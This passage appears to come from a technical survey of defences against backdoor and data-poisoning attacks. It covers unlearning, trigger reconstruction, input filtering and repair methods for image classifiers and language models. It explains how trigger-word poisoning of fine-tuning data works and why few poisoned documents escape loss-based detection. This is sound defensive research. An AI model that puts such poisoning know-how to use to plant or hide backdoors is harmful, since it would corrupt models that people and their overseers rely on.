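Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, reached a more negative conclusion. They gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned sample, and none could undo all the attacks. The evidence about backdoors is somewhat narrower than the title implies, because most of these attacks don't use a trigger. One attack makes an image classifier mislabel particular test images, and another lowers its overall accuracy.

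A third attack adds invisible random noise to training images, then checks whether the model still reacts to that exact noise after unlearning. This is a good test for someone who wants a model to lose every trace of its data, but a defender against backdoors can accept harmless traces of poisoned images if the trigger no longer works.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also explain that a high loss on the unlearned samples is weak evidence of unlearning, because the defender may have damaged the model while leaving much of what it learned from those samples intact. After gradient ascent, the defender should therefore also test the model on images that were not used in the unlearning.

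### With a few clean images but no training data

As Xie, Qi and colleagues point out in *BaDExpert* (2024), a defender who has only the finished model can't use defences that analyse the poisoned dataset or the course of training. Such a defender therefore can't use high-probability selection.

The defender can make substitutes for the poisoned samples, as Li and colleagues did when they unlearned triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse adjusts a pattern d and a mask m, which determines where the pattern appears, to change a clean image x into (1 − m)x + md. The defender adds the pattern found for the suspected target class to clean images, labels them with that class, and unlearns them using the same gradient ascent as in ABL.

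This brought the ASR down to between 0.12% and 5.33% under the four attacks tested, but the cost in clean accuracy varied:

| Attack | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.43% | 85.38% |
| Trojan | 82.14% | 79.78% |
| Blend | 84.51% | 83.11% |
| SIG | 84.16% | 80.53% |

Every image in the unlearn set carries the reconstructed pattern, so the set contains no false alarms in the usual sense. Success depends on how closely that pattern resembles the real trigger. Xie and colleagues warn that reconstruction often fails when the trigger transforms the whole image, because the search assumes a different kind of trigger. The good result for Blend shows that reconstruction can still work in such cases. But each of the four attacks uses a single fixed pattern, so the test doesn't cover WaNet or triggers that differ from image to image.

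The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes I-BAU, which Li compared with IEU, as using a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that makes the model misclassify many different images. The defender finds such a change, trains the model to label the altered images correctly, and repeats the search on the improved model, without trying to reconstruct the attacker's exact trigger. A backdoor is one of the easiest ways to make a model misclassify many images at once, so removing these weaknesses should also weaken the backdoor.

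Other repair methods start from clean images alone. Chen and colleagues gave four of them 1% of the training data and tested them against the same attacks as D-BR:

| Method | How it works | CIFAR-10: ASR / CA | CIFAR-100: ASR / CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on the clean images | 77.41% / 90.05% | 91.46% / 72.83% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Removes units that react strongly to small disturbances | 14.30% / 84.91% | 0.01% / 66.59% |
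| Neural Attention Distillation | Uses a fine-tuned copy to guide the model's internal activity | 16.93% / 83.69% | 74.83% / 71.01% |
| Mode Connectivity Repair | Looks for a safer model on a path between two trained models | 30.05% / 92.92% | 5.27% / 73.80% |

On CIFAR-10, each method left at least one attack with an ASR above 50%. D-BR's averages were much better, which shows how useful the training data are, although D-BR's own developers reported those averages.

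A defender can also unlearn the clean images first. Xie and colleagues mislabel a few clean images, for example by shifting each label to the next class, and train a copy of the model on them at a low learning rate. The copy, which they call a backdoor expert, loses the ability to classify ordinary images but keeps the backdoor.

Methods that unlearn and then relearn can use the same effect to repair a model. After the model has forgotten the clean images, the defender briefly trains it to recognise them again and observes which internal units change. Units that matter for the backdoor may behave differently from those that matter for ordinary images, so the defender can remove the backdoor units without seeing the trigger.

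BaDExpert leaves the original model unchanged and filters its inputs instead. For each new image, it takes the class that the original model predicts and calculates

score = (probability from a copy fine-tuned on clean images) / (probability from the backdoor expert).

Suppose the original model classifies an image of a frog with the trigger patch as an aeroplane. The fine-tuned copy gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.10 and the backdoor expert gives it 0.90, so the score is about 0.11 and the filter rejects the image. A clean image of an aeroplane might get 0.95 and 0.05, for a score of 19. In a test with WaNet on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues detected more than 97% of triggered images while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean ones.

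The backdoor expert might also solve the scoring problem for a defender who has the training data. It should give high probability to the labels of poisoned samples and low probability to most clean labels, even if the original model predicts both with near certainty. HARVEY's reference model works on a similar principle. Scoring a training set with a backdoor expert is only a suggestion, and a defender would need to check whether clean images from the target class also score highly.

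### Language models

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The usual loss on a text of T tokens is an average:

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens).

Averaging the loss over a whole document can hide the backdoor. Suppose a document has 500 tokens, and the attacker's chosen output takes up ten of them. If learning the backdoor lowers the loss on those ten tokens from 3.0 to 0.1, the document's average loss falls by only 0.058. The averages of ordinary documents probably differ by much more than that. A defender would do better to score the response separately from the prompt, or to look for short stretches with unusually low loss.

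Many harmless texts also have a low loss, such as standard licences, famous quotations and web pages that appear many times in the model's data. Text has no fixed list of classes, so a defender cannot look for a class that stands out, but they can group similar responses and look for a suspiciously common group.

A model trained on a very large dataset may see most documents only once, which leaves no early and late epochs to compare. Scoring the data also takes about a third as much computation as training the same model on it once. A smaller scoring model would need less computation, but it might not learn the backdoor in the same way.

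The poison may also be extremely rare. Experiments on language models suggest that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to implant a backdoor, even as the training set grows. If 250 out of ten million documents are poisoned, ABL's usual 1% selection would contain 100,000 documents, and at most 0.25% of them could be poisoned. Gradient ascent on that selection would mostly make the model forget ordinary text.

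Fine-tuning is a more promising case because the dataset is smaller and the developer often still has it. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on a model fine-tuned to classify text as positive or negative. The attacker picks a word such as "Disney" and alters the training prompts that contain it, so that the fine-tuned model gives a chosen answer whenever the word appears. Because the answers are short and fixed, this task is much more like image classification than open-ended writing.

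Without the training data, the defender needs a known trigger, a reconstructed one or a repair method that works from clean text. Reconstructing a trigger is harder for text than for images, because the trigger could be a rare word, a phrase or a writing style. Even if the defender finds and unlearns one trigger, the model could still contain others.

### What each defender can do

| What the defender has | What they can do | Main limitation | Evidence |
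|---|---|---|---|
| Finished image model and training data | Score the data with the finished model | Clean and poisoned samples have similar probabilities | Untested as a complete defence |
| The same, with early checkpoints or a loss for each sample | Select by early loss, then unlearn from the finished model | Ordinary training may not separate the samples well | Selection tested, the full procedure untested |
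| Finished image model and training data, with time to train a scoring model | Select with the new model, then alternate unlearning with training on probable clean samples | The selection must also find reliable clean samples | Chen and colleagues tested both loss and transformation scores |
| Finished image model, training data and some confirmed poison | Dampen the weights most important for the poison | False alarms may damage the model | Works well in Potion with confirmed poison, untested with high-probability selection |
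| Finished image model and a few clean images | Reconstruct a trigger, use a repair method or filter the inputs | High-probability selection is impossible | Trigger unlearning worked on four fixed triggers, untested there on triggers that vary |
| Language model and its fine-tuning data | Score the responses and unlearn suspicious examples | Low average loss is common in harmless text | High-probability selection untested for open-ended responses |
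| Language model without its training data | Unlearn a known or reconstructed trigger | Other triggers may remain | High-probability selection is impossible |
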